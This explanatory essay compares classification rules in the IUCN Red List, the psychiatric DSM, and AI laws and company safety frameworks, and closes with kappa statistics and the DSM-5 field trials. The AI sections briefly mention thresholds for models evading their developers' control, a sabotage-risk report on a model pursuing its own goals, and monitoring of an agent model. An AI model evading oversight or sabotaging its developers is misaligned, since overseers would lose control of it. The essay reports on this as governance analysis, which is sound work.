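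As a last resort, assessors can label a species Data Deficient, which IUCN reserves for cases where the data are so uncertain that any category is plausible. The label isn't a category of threat, but IUCN warns readers not to treat these species as safe, and suggests giving them the same attention as threatened ones until somebody can assess them. IUCN also discourages assessors from using the label freely. If a frog lived in one small valley and nobody has seen it for decades, calling it threatened may be justified even though nobody knows how many are left.

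The warning is necessary because people who use lists tend to look for species in the threatened categories. According to the guidelines, a Data Deficient species may be a less obvious target for conservation even when its needs are great. Assessors may prefer the label because it doesn't commit them to a judgment, and IUCN notes that they can be very strongly inclined to use it. Akçakaya and colleagues report that the share of Data Deficient species has been falling for a decade, probably because of better data and better guidance.

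These choices affect what the list shows. Mace and colleagues say that anyone reading a Red List should keep its compromises in mind, including the treatment of uncertainty, depleted species and poorly known species.

### Why psychiatrists wrote down their rules

The American psychiatric manual once relied on verbal definitions much as the Red List did. Its 1968 edition, DSM-II, described depressive neurosis as "an excessive reaction of depression due to an internal conflict" or to an event such as losing a loved one. A psychiatrist had to decide how much sadness was excessive and assume the psychoanalytic idea that internal conflicts cause depression.

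According to statistics from the 1950s and 1960s, American mental hospitals admitted far more people diagnosed with schizophrenia than British ones did, and far fewer diagnosed with manic-depressive illness. Either the two populations had different illnesses or their doctors used different concepts. The US–UK Diagnostic Project interviewed newly admitted patients in New York and London with the same questions and applied the same definitions to both groups. The hospitals' own doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia in about 62 percent of the New York patients and 34 percent of the London ones. The project's psychiatrists diagnosed it in about 29 and 35 percent, respectively.

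Members of the project also showed filmed interviews to psychiatrists in both countries. After watching the same interview with one male patient, 69 percent of the Americans and 2 percent of the British diagnosed schizophrenia.

Most of the difference between the countries therefore lay in what doctors meant by "schizophrenia". The study didn't show that the British meaning was better, but which meaning doctors used was becoming urgent for patients. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, so a manic patient diagnosed with schizophrenia might miss out on an effective drug.

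Meanwhile, psychiatrists at Washington University in St Louis were writing explicit criteria for their own research. John Feighner, then a trainee there, published them with senior colleagues in 1972. For a definite diagnosis of depression, a patient needed low mood and at least five of eight other symptoms, in an illness that had lasted at least a month. Four of the eight made the diagnosis "probable". Counting symptoms came partly from a 1957 study by Walter Cassidy, who had required six symptoms out of ten. When a colleague later asked him why he chose six, he said it "sounded about right".

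In 1974 the association chose Spitzer to lead the next revision of its manual. He had helped to show how often psychiatrists disagreed about the same patient. He recruited several people with ties to St Louis. He and two colleagues expanded Feighner's criteria into a larger set for research, and his task force then wrote criteria of the same kind for the whole manual. DSM-III appeared in 1980. For most disorders it gave a list of symptoms, a minimum duration and conditions that ruled out the diagnosis.

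The task force described its approach as neutral about causes. A psychoanalyst and a colleague who studied brain chemistry could agree that a man slept badly and had lost interest in his children without agreeing on why. This was an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense, since each could accept the diagnosis for his own reasons. The manual included causes when doctors agreed on them, as with brain damage. Post-traumatic stress disorder, new in 1980, required a distressing event.

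Many psychoanalysts did not see the manual as neutral. They believed that symptoms were the surface of an illness and that the conflict beneath was the illness itself, so a manual that listed only symptoms left out what they treated. They particularly objected to the removal of the word "neurosis". Shortly before publication the two sides agreed to put some of the old terms back in brackets, so "dysthymic disorder", a long-lasting low mood, was followed by "(or depressive neurosis)". This compromise let the association publish the manual, but psychiatrists now diagnosed the disorder by the criteria.

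### Five symptoms out of nine

The rule for depression took its present form in a revision of 1987. The nine symptoms are:

1. low mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a marked change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. restlessness or slowed movement
6. tiredness
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

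To be diagnosed with major depression, a patient needs at least five of the manual's nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment and must not result from drugs or another medical condition. Criteria like these are *polythetic*, meaning that a patient must have enough of the listed items, but no particular set of them.

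There are 256 different combinations of symptoms that meet the threshold of five out of nine: 126 with five symptoms, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine. This is exactly half of the 512 possible combinations, because every combination of five or more symptoms leaves out a combination of four or fewer.

Some of the 256 combinations contain neither low mood nor loss of interest, so they don't qualify. Their symptoms all come from the other seven. There are 21 ways to choose five of those, 7 ways to choose six and 1 way to choose seven, which makes 29. That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 combinations that qualify.

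In 2015 Mark Zimmerman and colleagues reported finding 170 of the 227 possible symptom combinations among about 1,500 depressed outpatients. Longer lists with more groups of symptoms allow far more combinations. Isaac Galatzer-Levy and Richard Bryant calculated that a person can meet the 2013 criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder in 636,120 ways.

Two patients with depression can also have as few as one symptom in common, because the diagnosis requires at least five from a list of nine. A retired bus driver might be miserable, have lost his appetite, wake at three every morning, move slowly and always be exhausted. A student might say she isn't sad, but have lost interest in everything, sleep fourteen hours a day, feel worthless, be unable to follow a lecture and think about suicide. Both meet the rule, but the only symptom they share is disturbed sleep, which for him means sleeping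 too little and for her too much.

Critics reasonably doubt whether patients diagnosed with depression who have different symptoms have the same illness. If they don't, a study that gives them all the same drug may find a weak average effect, even if the drug works very well for some of them. Defenders can reply that the same illness often looks different in different people, and that requiring identical symptoms would leave many severely depressed patients without a diagnosis. The requirement for low mood or loss of interest is a compromise that keeps a common core without demanding a complete match.

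The minimum of five symptoms is no better justified than IUCN's thresholds. Spitzer told the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat that his group had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms seemed right and arrived at an arbitrary number. When Carlat asked why not four, Spitzer answered, "Because four just seemed like not enough. And six seemed like too much."

Counting symptoms also can't establish that anything in the patient has gone wrong, which is what Wakefield's definition requires. Many healthy people would have five of the nine symptoms two weeks after a husband or wife died. DSM-III therefore made an exception for bereavement. Wakefield and the sociologist Allan Horwitz argued in 2007 that the exception should also cover other losses, such as the end of a marriage or career, but the association removed it in 2013.

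### One sign or several

If IUCN adopted a counting rule like the psychiatric manual's and required a species to meet three of its five criteria, the petrel would still be listed as Vulnerable, since it meets A, B and C at that level. The Antarctic fur seal would no longer count as threatened. Its numbers have more than halved since 1999, but the remaining 944,000 are too numerous for criteria C and D and range too widely across the ocean for B. The population would have to fall by about another 99 percent to be small enough for C.

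If psychiatrists diagnosed depression in anyone with a single symptom from the list, parents of newborns would qualify because they lack sleep, and so would people with flu.

The Red List and the psychiatric manual could not swap rules, because their criteria are different sorts of evidence. Each Red List criterion is a sign of extinction risk, and a collapsing population is a serious sign on its own, even if the species has a large range. Most symptoms of depression are weak evidence individually, because bad sleep and tiredness have many causes. They become convincing when several appear together and last. Psychiatrists also have no agreed cause to look for, so they rely mostly on this clustering of symptoms.

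Each design leads to its own kind of mistake. When meeting one criterion is enough for a label, every extra criterion adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of five criteria wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe species, and the errors were unrelated, about 23 percent of safe species would be flagged. The CITES paper accepts some false alarms of this kind to avoid missing a genuine collapse. For example, a well-managed fishery may reduce a stock on purpose and then hold it steady, and the fish can look threatened until the decline slows.

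A symptom count is more likely to miss people. Every symptom has the same weight, so a woman with low mood, insomnia, guilt and a plan to kill herself has four symptoms and misses the threshold of five, while a man with five milder ones meets it. Clinicians wouldn't send her home for that reason. The manual has a category for depressive conditions that cause real distress but don't meet the full criteria, and another, unspecified depressive disorder, for cases where the clinician lacks information, as may happen in an emergency department. The second is the closest thing in the manual to Data Deficient, but it is still a diagnosis, and the patient can start treatment under it. A Data Deficient species isn't listed as threatened unless further data show that it is.

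Gallie's bowling fans could never agree on how to weigh speed against accuracy, and the two designs handle this kind of problem differently. IUCN avoids weighing a small range against a rapid decline by letting the worse result set the species' category. The depression criteria have to combine different symptoms in one total. Two symptoms have a special role and the rest count equally, although few psychiatrists would say that tiredness matters as much as wanting to die.

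## How AI laws and company frameworks define dangerous models

The biologists who designed the Red List criteria and the psychiatrists who wrote the DSM had thousands of past cases to learn from. People who write rules about dangerous AI models have almost none, since no model has yet caused a disaster on the scale they want to prevent. Instead, legislators mostly count the computing power developers use to train a model, and companies describe abilities they think would make a model dangerous.

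### Whether people could agree on what is dangerous

"Dangerous capability" meets most of Gallie's conditions, if words of warning count as well as words of praise. Danger has several parts, including how much harm a capability could do, how many people could use it to do harm, and how much good it does in other hands, and competent people rank these differently. The concept is also open, because a capability's danger depends on the rest of the world. Help with designing a virus would be less dangerous if every firm that sells made-to-order DNA checked its customers and governments could produce a vaccine within weeks.

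The parties share something like an exemplar, although it is imaginary. Almost everyone would call a model dangerous if it could guide any adult through making and spreading smallpox in a garage. People disagree about models that fall short of this. The rivalry between the parties may have improved the definitions a little, as Gallie hoped it would. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, credits a rival document by Meta with helping to shape some of its criteria.

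Companies have competed to say that they have built AGI, but they have a reason not to call their own models dangerous, because a company that does so has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay the release. The label also brings some free advertising for the model's power, so companies have some incentive to use it.

The larger difference is that much of the argument about danger is over facts that testers could discover. A thought experiment shows how much disagreement would remain if they did.

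### Sixty volunteers and a harmless virus

A company gives sixty people with biology degrees a written method for growing a harmless virus, because the work resembles a step in making a biological weapon. Thirty can use the internet but not AI, and three succeed. The other thirty also use the company's newest model, and nine succeed.

One biologist doubts that the model helped. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. She also doubts that an experiment with a harmless virus in a university laboratory shows much about what a criminal could do in a garage. A trial with six hundred volunteers would do much to resolve her first doubt. A more realistic trial would reduce the second, though nobody could ethically run a fully realistic one.

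The company then recruits thirty more volunteers and gives them a free model that anyone could have downloaded a year ago. Eight of them succeed. A manager points out that the new model is barely better than one that is already freely available. A critic replies that three times as many people succeed with the new model as without AI. Both are right about the numbers, but they disagree about the *baseline*, meaning what the new model should be compared with. Testing more volunteers won't settle which baseline to use.

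Either choice can lead to bad decisions. If the manager always compares a new model with last year's, he can approve every release because each one adds little, even as the number who succeed rises from three to five to seven to nine. The critic may hold back a model that would have been useful in hospitals and gives criminals nothing new, because she always compares it with a world without AI.

Even people who agree on the facts and the baseline can disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone believes that releasing the model would raise the chance of a deadly attack in the next ten years from 1 percent to 1.5 percent and bring a better malaria vaccine a year closer. One person thinks the extra half percentage point is an outrageous gamble with strangers' lives. Another answers that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children. This is the part of the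 dispute that could be permanent, like the nurse and the piano student's argument over "unreasonable".

### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act postpones these arguments by starting with a measure of computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would reach that threshold in just under twelve days.

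Officials can apply a threshold based on training compute before a model exists, because a company has to buy or rent the chips and so knows in advance how much computing power it will use. The Act requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. For years, developers who used more computing power in training generally got more capable models, so compute was a reasonable proxy for capability.

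The Act defines what the number stands for much more loosely. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the European market, either because the models are so widely used or because of foreseeable harm to areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is an odd way to define danger, since a model can fall behind the most advanced ones without becoming any safer. The fixed number partly corrects for this, because a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities after better models appear.

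The Act allows exceptions to the presumption in both directions. A company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite being over the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that is under it. The Act lists factors for the Commission to consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. A model counts as having a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union can use it. Unlike the DSM's criteria for depression, the list has no rule for how many items are enough, so the Commission has to weigh them itself.

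California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, including operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Unlike the European definition, its definition of *catastrophic risk* sets numerical thresholds. There must be a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

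These numbers specify how severe the harm must be but not how likely. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and lawyers could dispute whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is material. IUCN's criterion E, by contrast, specifies both the event and its probability, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction within 100 years. SB 53 does settle the baseline, at least for information, by excluding what people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model like the ones it regulates. A developer can therefore argue that the information was already available in a library, but not that it was available from a rival's chatbot.

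Both laws still worked this way in the middle of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, but these mainly concerned other parts of the law and kept the 10²⁵ threshold. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework refers to legal compute thresholds and repeats the Californian figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

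OpenAI sets a much higher bar in its Preparedness Framework, where "severe harm" starts at thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under the Californian definition but would fall short of OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, with existential threats as one example, and leaves SB 53's numbers to separate compliance documents. A company may reasonably reserve its most expensive precautions for the worst outcomes, just as Austria's parliament could choose one age for voting and another for adulthood. But two people who both speak of "catastrophic" risk may mean amounts of harm that differ by a factor of a hundred or more without noticing.

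California mostly leaves it to companies to decide which abilities make a model dangerous, by requiring large developers to publish frameworks with their own thresholds. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks had already served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. OpenAI's compliance document repeats the biological thresholds of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

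### Where computing power stops being a guide

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Anthropic uses a threefold gain in efficiency each year as an illustration. At that rate, if a developer needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model in January 2026, another developer could build an equally capable one a year later with 10²⁶, which is no longer over the Californian threshold. By early 2030 the same ability would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the European threshold as well. The model would be just as dangerous, and many more people could afford to build it.

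Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have further weakened the connection between the computing power used to train a model and its abilities. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. These models also do better when given more time to work on a problem, and neither law counts the computing power used to run a model after training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold.

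A model's abilities also depend on the software around it, which may let it search the web, run programs or try again after a mistake. OpenAI tests its models with the best such software available and treats the results as a lower bound on their abilities, since someone may later build better software. A model could therefore become dangerous without any further training.

Some of the most important tools for biology take far less compute to train than either threshold. Training Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of the European threshold. The European presumption would not apply to it anyway, because it isn't a general-purpose model. Conversely, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that only composes music.

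The thresholds work fairly well for deciding which companies have to test their models, but they are a poor measure of danger. A false alarm only means that a rich company does some unneeded testing. Missing a dangerous model that falls below a threshold is more serious, because its developer may never look for the danger and the European Commission can designate only the models it hears about.

### The companies' wording for biological weapons

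Company frameworks instead start from what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that most of the frameworks describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities and that eight include conditions for halting development. The wording can differ widely, as the table shows for three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons. It uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

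| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much it helps | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly" | "Uplift" in reference scenarios |
| Compared with what | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Not stated | A world without generative AI |
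| With what task | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Making or obtaining chemical or biological weapons, and deploying them | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks |
| With what result | More frequent attacks of a known kind | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The three companies could reach different verdicts on the same model even if they all interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose a model helps a trained virologist who works alone with second-hand equipment, but doesn't help beginners. It doesn't meet OpenAI's or Anthropic's threshold because she isn't a novice, but it might meet Google DeepMind's because she has few resources. Another model that can teach a chemistry graduate to make a toxin but not to spread it could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment.

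Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" also differs from the others. It means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a tiny increase in the chance of an enormous disaster could count. A company that applied the phrase strictly would have to estimate that chance, and nobody has good data for it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher thresholds are for models that could help make weapons nobody has made before. OpenAI's "Critical" level applies if a model enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the worst on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list, which includes smallpox and plague. It also applies if a model connected to laboratory equipment can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of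 world-leading specialists. It compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. In footnotes, it suggests that a small number might mean hundreds, that well funded might mean millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and that the harm should be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind has no higher level for these weapons. In April 2026 it added a lower one, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

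### Which terms a tester can measure

Testers can check some of these terms directly, such as whether a volunteer has a science degree, whether a model finished a task without human help, or whether a pathogen appears on an official list. Setting the baseline at "tools available in 2021" stops it from rising every time a company releases a better chatbot, but testers may struggle to recreate the conditions of that year. Even if they forbid volunteers to use AI, search engines now answer questions with AI, and many of the web pages that volunteers will find were written by AI too.

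"Novice" is a loose term. A person with a geology degree and a person who has spent three years growing cells in a laboratory both have some technical background. Researchers who run these trials have defined the term differently and have used different baselines and scoring rules, so their results are hard to compare.

The definitions depend most on the words "meaningful" and "significantly", and neither is defined by a number. In the experiment with sixty volunteers, the model raised the number of successes from three to nine. A company could call this meaningful because the number tripled, or deny it because 21 of the 30 people with the model still failed. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but it makes the final decision through what it calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind concedes that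 its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

The companies could set a threshold such as "doubles the rate of success", which would be no more arbitrary than requiring five symptoms out of nine. But Anthropic explains in its policy's change log that in 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. It now requires an argument that a model is safe. These reasons are fair when a test can be out of date within months, but the change gives outsiders less to check.

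The same companies do use numbers in their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's tests is whether a step between generations of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Companies can observe their own research every day, but nobody can safely observe how often beginners succeed in making weapons. Anthropic has still struggled to write its threshold, which it revised twice between April and July 2026 and says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

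Precise wording can also describe the wrong thing. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls this threshold "pretty vague". It also objects to the emphasis on automation, because AI might greatly help human hackers long before it can replace them.

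Before choosing any of this wording, a company has to decide which abilities get a threshold. OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria. It made nuclear weapons a topic for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Google DeepMind's framework includes both, though it calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory.

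The most troubling of OpenAI's criteria is that a risk must be measurable. This keeps the company from making promises it couldn't check, but it also excludes dangers that may be just as serious and that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI does list some dangers it is still learning to measure as research topics, much as IUCN has a label for species it can't assess.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

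OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define their biological thresholds against a baseline without modern AI, as the critic of the virus experiment would want. But when deciding how to handle a model that has crossed a threshold, they also allow the manager's comparison. Google DeepMind may consider whether other companies' public models are just as capable and have weaker protections, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

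It makes sense to use an old baseline for the label and a newer one for triggering safeguards. The old baseline keeps the label from disappearing as everyone's models improve, and the newer one keeps companies from paying for safeguards that protect nobody. The risk is that each company lowers its safeguards because another already has. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above its rival's limits how far it would lower them, but several companies could still keep lowering theirs in response to one another.

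Anthropic has changed its position on this more openly than the other two. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI, the original policy also committed the company to pausing if it couldn't provide those safeguards in time. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

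None of the three companies puts a number on the risk it will accept. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it, Google DeepMind's must bring it to an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. People who disagree about the malaria vaccine could all accept these phrases. In Sunstein's terms, they would be agreeing on a principle and leaving the harder question of what satisfies it to whoever applies it.

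### When nobody can rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. These safeguards included automatic filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet.

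Anthropic switched on the safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It said that it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for earlier models. Applying the safeguards therefore did not depend on settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI now states in its Frontier Governance Framework that, out of caution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

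OpenAI then applied the same reasoning to a higher threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, the model it released the next month as GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

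In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it stopped some of the work and continued the rest under stricter rules while it improved the safeguards. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

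By 1 September OpenAI no longer treated the matter as uncertain, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model does meet the threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user into an administrator. In another test it found two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and used them in an attack. Whether a browser, its engine and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI may have had evidence it didn't publish. It released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers.

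The August warning therefore turned out to be right, and the precautions had a head start of more than three weeks. One case can't show how often such warnings will be right. A company that never issued a false alarm would probably be waiting too long to warn.

IUCN's assessors do much the same. When they have only a rough idea of how many petrels there were in 1981, they choose the most serious threatened category that is still plausible. The two approaches differ when there is hardly any evidence. IUCN lists a species that biologists know almost nothing about as Data Deficient, which doesn't count as threatened, while a model that testers can't clear gets the safeguards.

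Cost explains much of the difference. The Red List covers so many species that treating every little-known beetle as threatened would spread conservation money very thinly. A company releases only a few of its most powerful models each year, and it can remove a filter later if the fear proves groundless. Extinction is irreversible, so with unlimited money there would be a strong case for treating little-known beetles the way Anthropic treated Opus 4.

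The companies' rule also gives them a better reason to look for evidence. On the Red List, a species that nobody has counted may end up in a lower category than it deserves. If ruling out the danger is the only way to avoid safeguards, a company that skips a test should still need them. This depends on the company admitting that it hasn't ruled out the danger, and for now each company judges its own models.

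"Rule out" is also no more exact than "meaningful". No experiment can show that a model will never help anybody make a weapon, so someone has to decide which risks are remote enough to ignore. A company that worried about remote risks would apply the safeguards to all its models, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest. A company that tolerated more risk could clear almost any of its models.

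Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 with another threshold, for models that could automate the work of its junior researchers. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) states that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it was limiting the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had already promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

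## Testing whether criteria give consistent and accurate results

Written criteria leave room for judgement, so two competent people can still label the same case differently. They can also agree and both be wrong. If two driving examiners fail every learner who stalls the engine, they will agree about almost every candidate, which makes their verdicts *reliable*. But if people who stall during a test cause no more accidents than anyone else, the verdicts have little *validity*, because a driving test is meant to identify who can drive safely.

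### Agreement beyond luck

Counting how often two judges agree flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction called *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses depression in 35 of them. Both diagnose it in 20 patients and neither does in 50, so they agree on 70. If each had picked 35 patients at random, on average both would have said yes to 12.25 percent of the patients (0.35 × 0.35) and no to 42.25 percent (0.65 × 0.65), for a total agreement of 54.5 percent. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the clinicians achieved. Here it is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.34.

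The correction matters most for rare conditions. If each clinician had diagnosed only 15 patients and they had still agreed on 70, they would not have diagnosed any of the same people. Their raw agreement would be unchanged, but kappa would be −0.18, which is worse than chance.

Scores of this kind can also be very low when raters mostly agree. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to rate 37 legal requirements that a software tool had written. On correctness, 91 percent of pairs of experts agreed on whether a requirement deserved a good or a poor score, yet a relative of kappa came out at −0.13. Nearly every score was a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so chance would have produced almost as much agreement. The experts may have been right to approve everything, but a useful test of agreement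 needs a mixture of good and bad cases, and this set had hardly any bad ones.

### Two interviews with the same patient

The American Psychiatric Association tested draft criteria for DSM-5 at eleven medical centres in the United States and Canada between December 2010 and October 2011. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports that 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86 percent of the patients had a second interview with a different clinician, between four hours and two weeks after the first. The organisers wanted a gap long enough to keep the two diagnoses independent and short enough that few patients would recover or fall ill in between.

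The organisers randomly assigned patients to clinicians who didn't know about their earlier diagnoses. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then filled in a computer checklist of symptoms. They had only the sort of training any clinician could expect once the manual came out. The organisers also included patients who had several disorders at once.

A centre choosing patients at random would have had to recruit 560 to find 28 with a disorder that affects one patient in twenty. So the centres recruited extra patients who seemed likely to have the rarer disorders, and the statisticians corrected for this afterwards.

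In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) called a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good", 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" and anything lower "unacceptable". Of the 23 results precise enough to report, 14 were good or very good, six were questionable and three were unacceptable. The table shows some of these results.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all centres | Lowest and highest centre |
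|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mostly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder, children | 0.69 | 0.66 and 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depression, adults | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |
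| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One centre only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, adults | 0.00 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

The result for major depression was the most worrying, because so many people receive the diagnosis. If two clinicians each diagnosed it in 30 of the same 100 patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that about half the patients diagnosed by one would not be diagnosed by the other. The association had not changed the criteria for depression since the previous edition, so the revision can't explain the low figure.

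Regier and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement between clinicians arises because patients have several disorders. At the Houston centre, many patients met the criteria for some combination of post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems. One clinician might record all four, while another might decide that post-traumatic stress accounted for everything the patient described and record only that. The two would agree about the post-traumatic stress and disagree about the rest, even if they had heard the same story.

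The differences between centres are almost as striking. For mild neurocognitive disorder, a modest decline in memory or thinking, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles, although both used the same written criteria on the same computer system. Reliability therefore depends on who applies the criteria and to which patients, so a good figure from one clinic doesn't guarantee a good one elsewhere.

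The association did not decide which diagnoses to include on the results alone. It left mixed anxiety-depressive disorder out of the final manual but kept major depression and added disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for children with severe and frequent temper outbursts. That new diagnosis had a kappa of 0.49 at one centre, where many of the children were in hospital, and 0.06 and 0.11 at two others.

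### Whether psychiatrists lowered the bar

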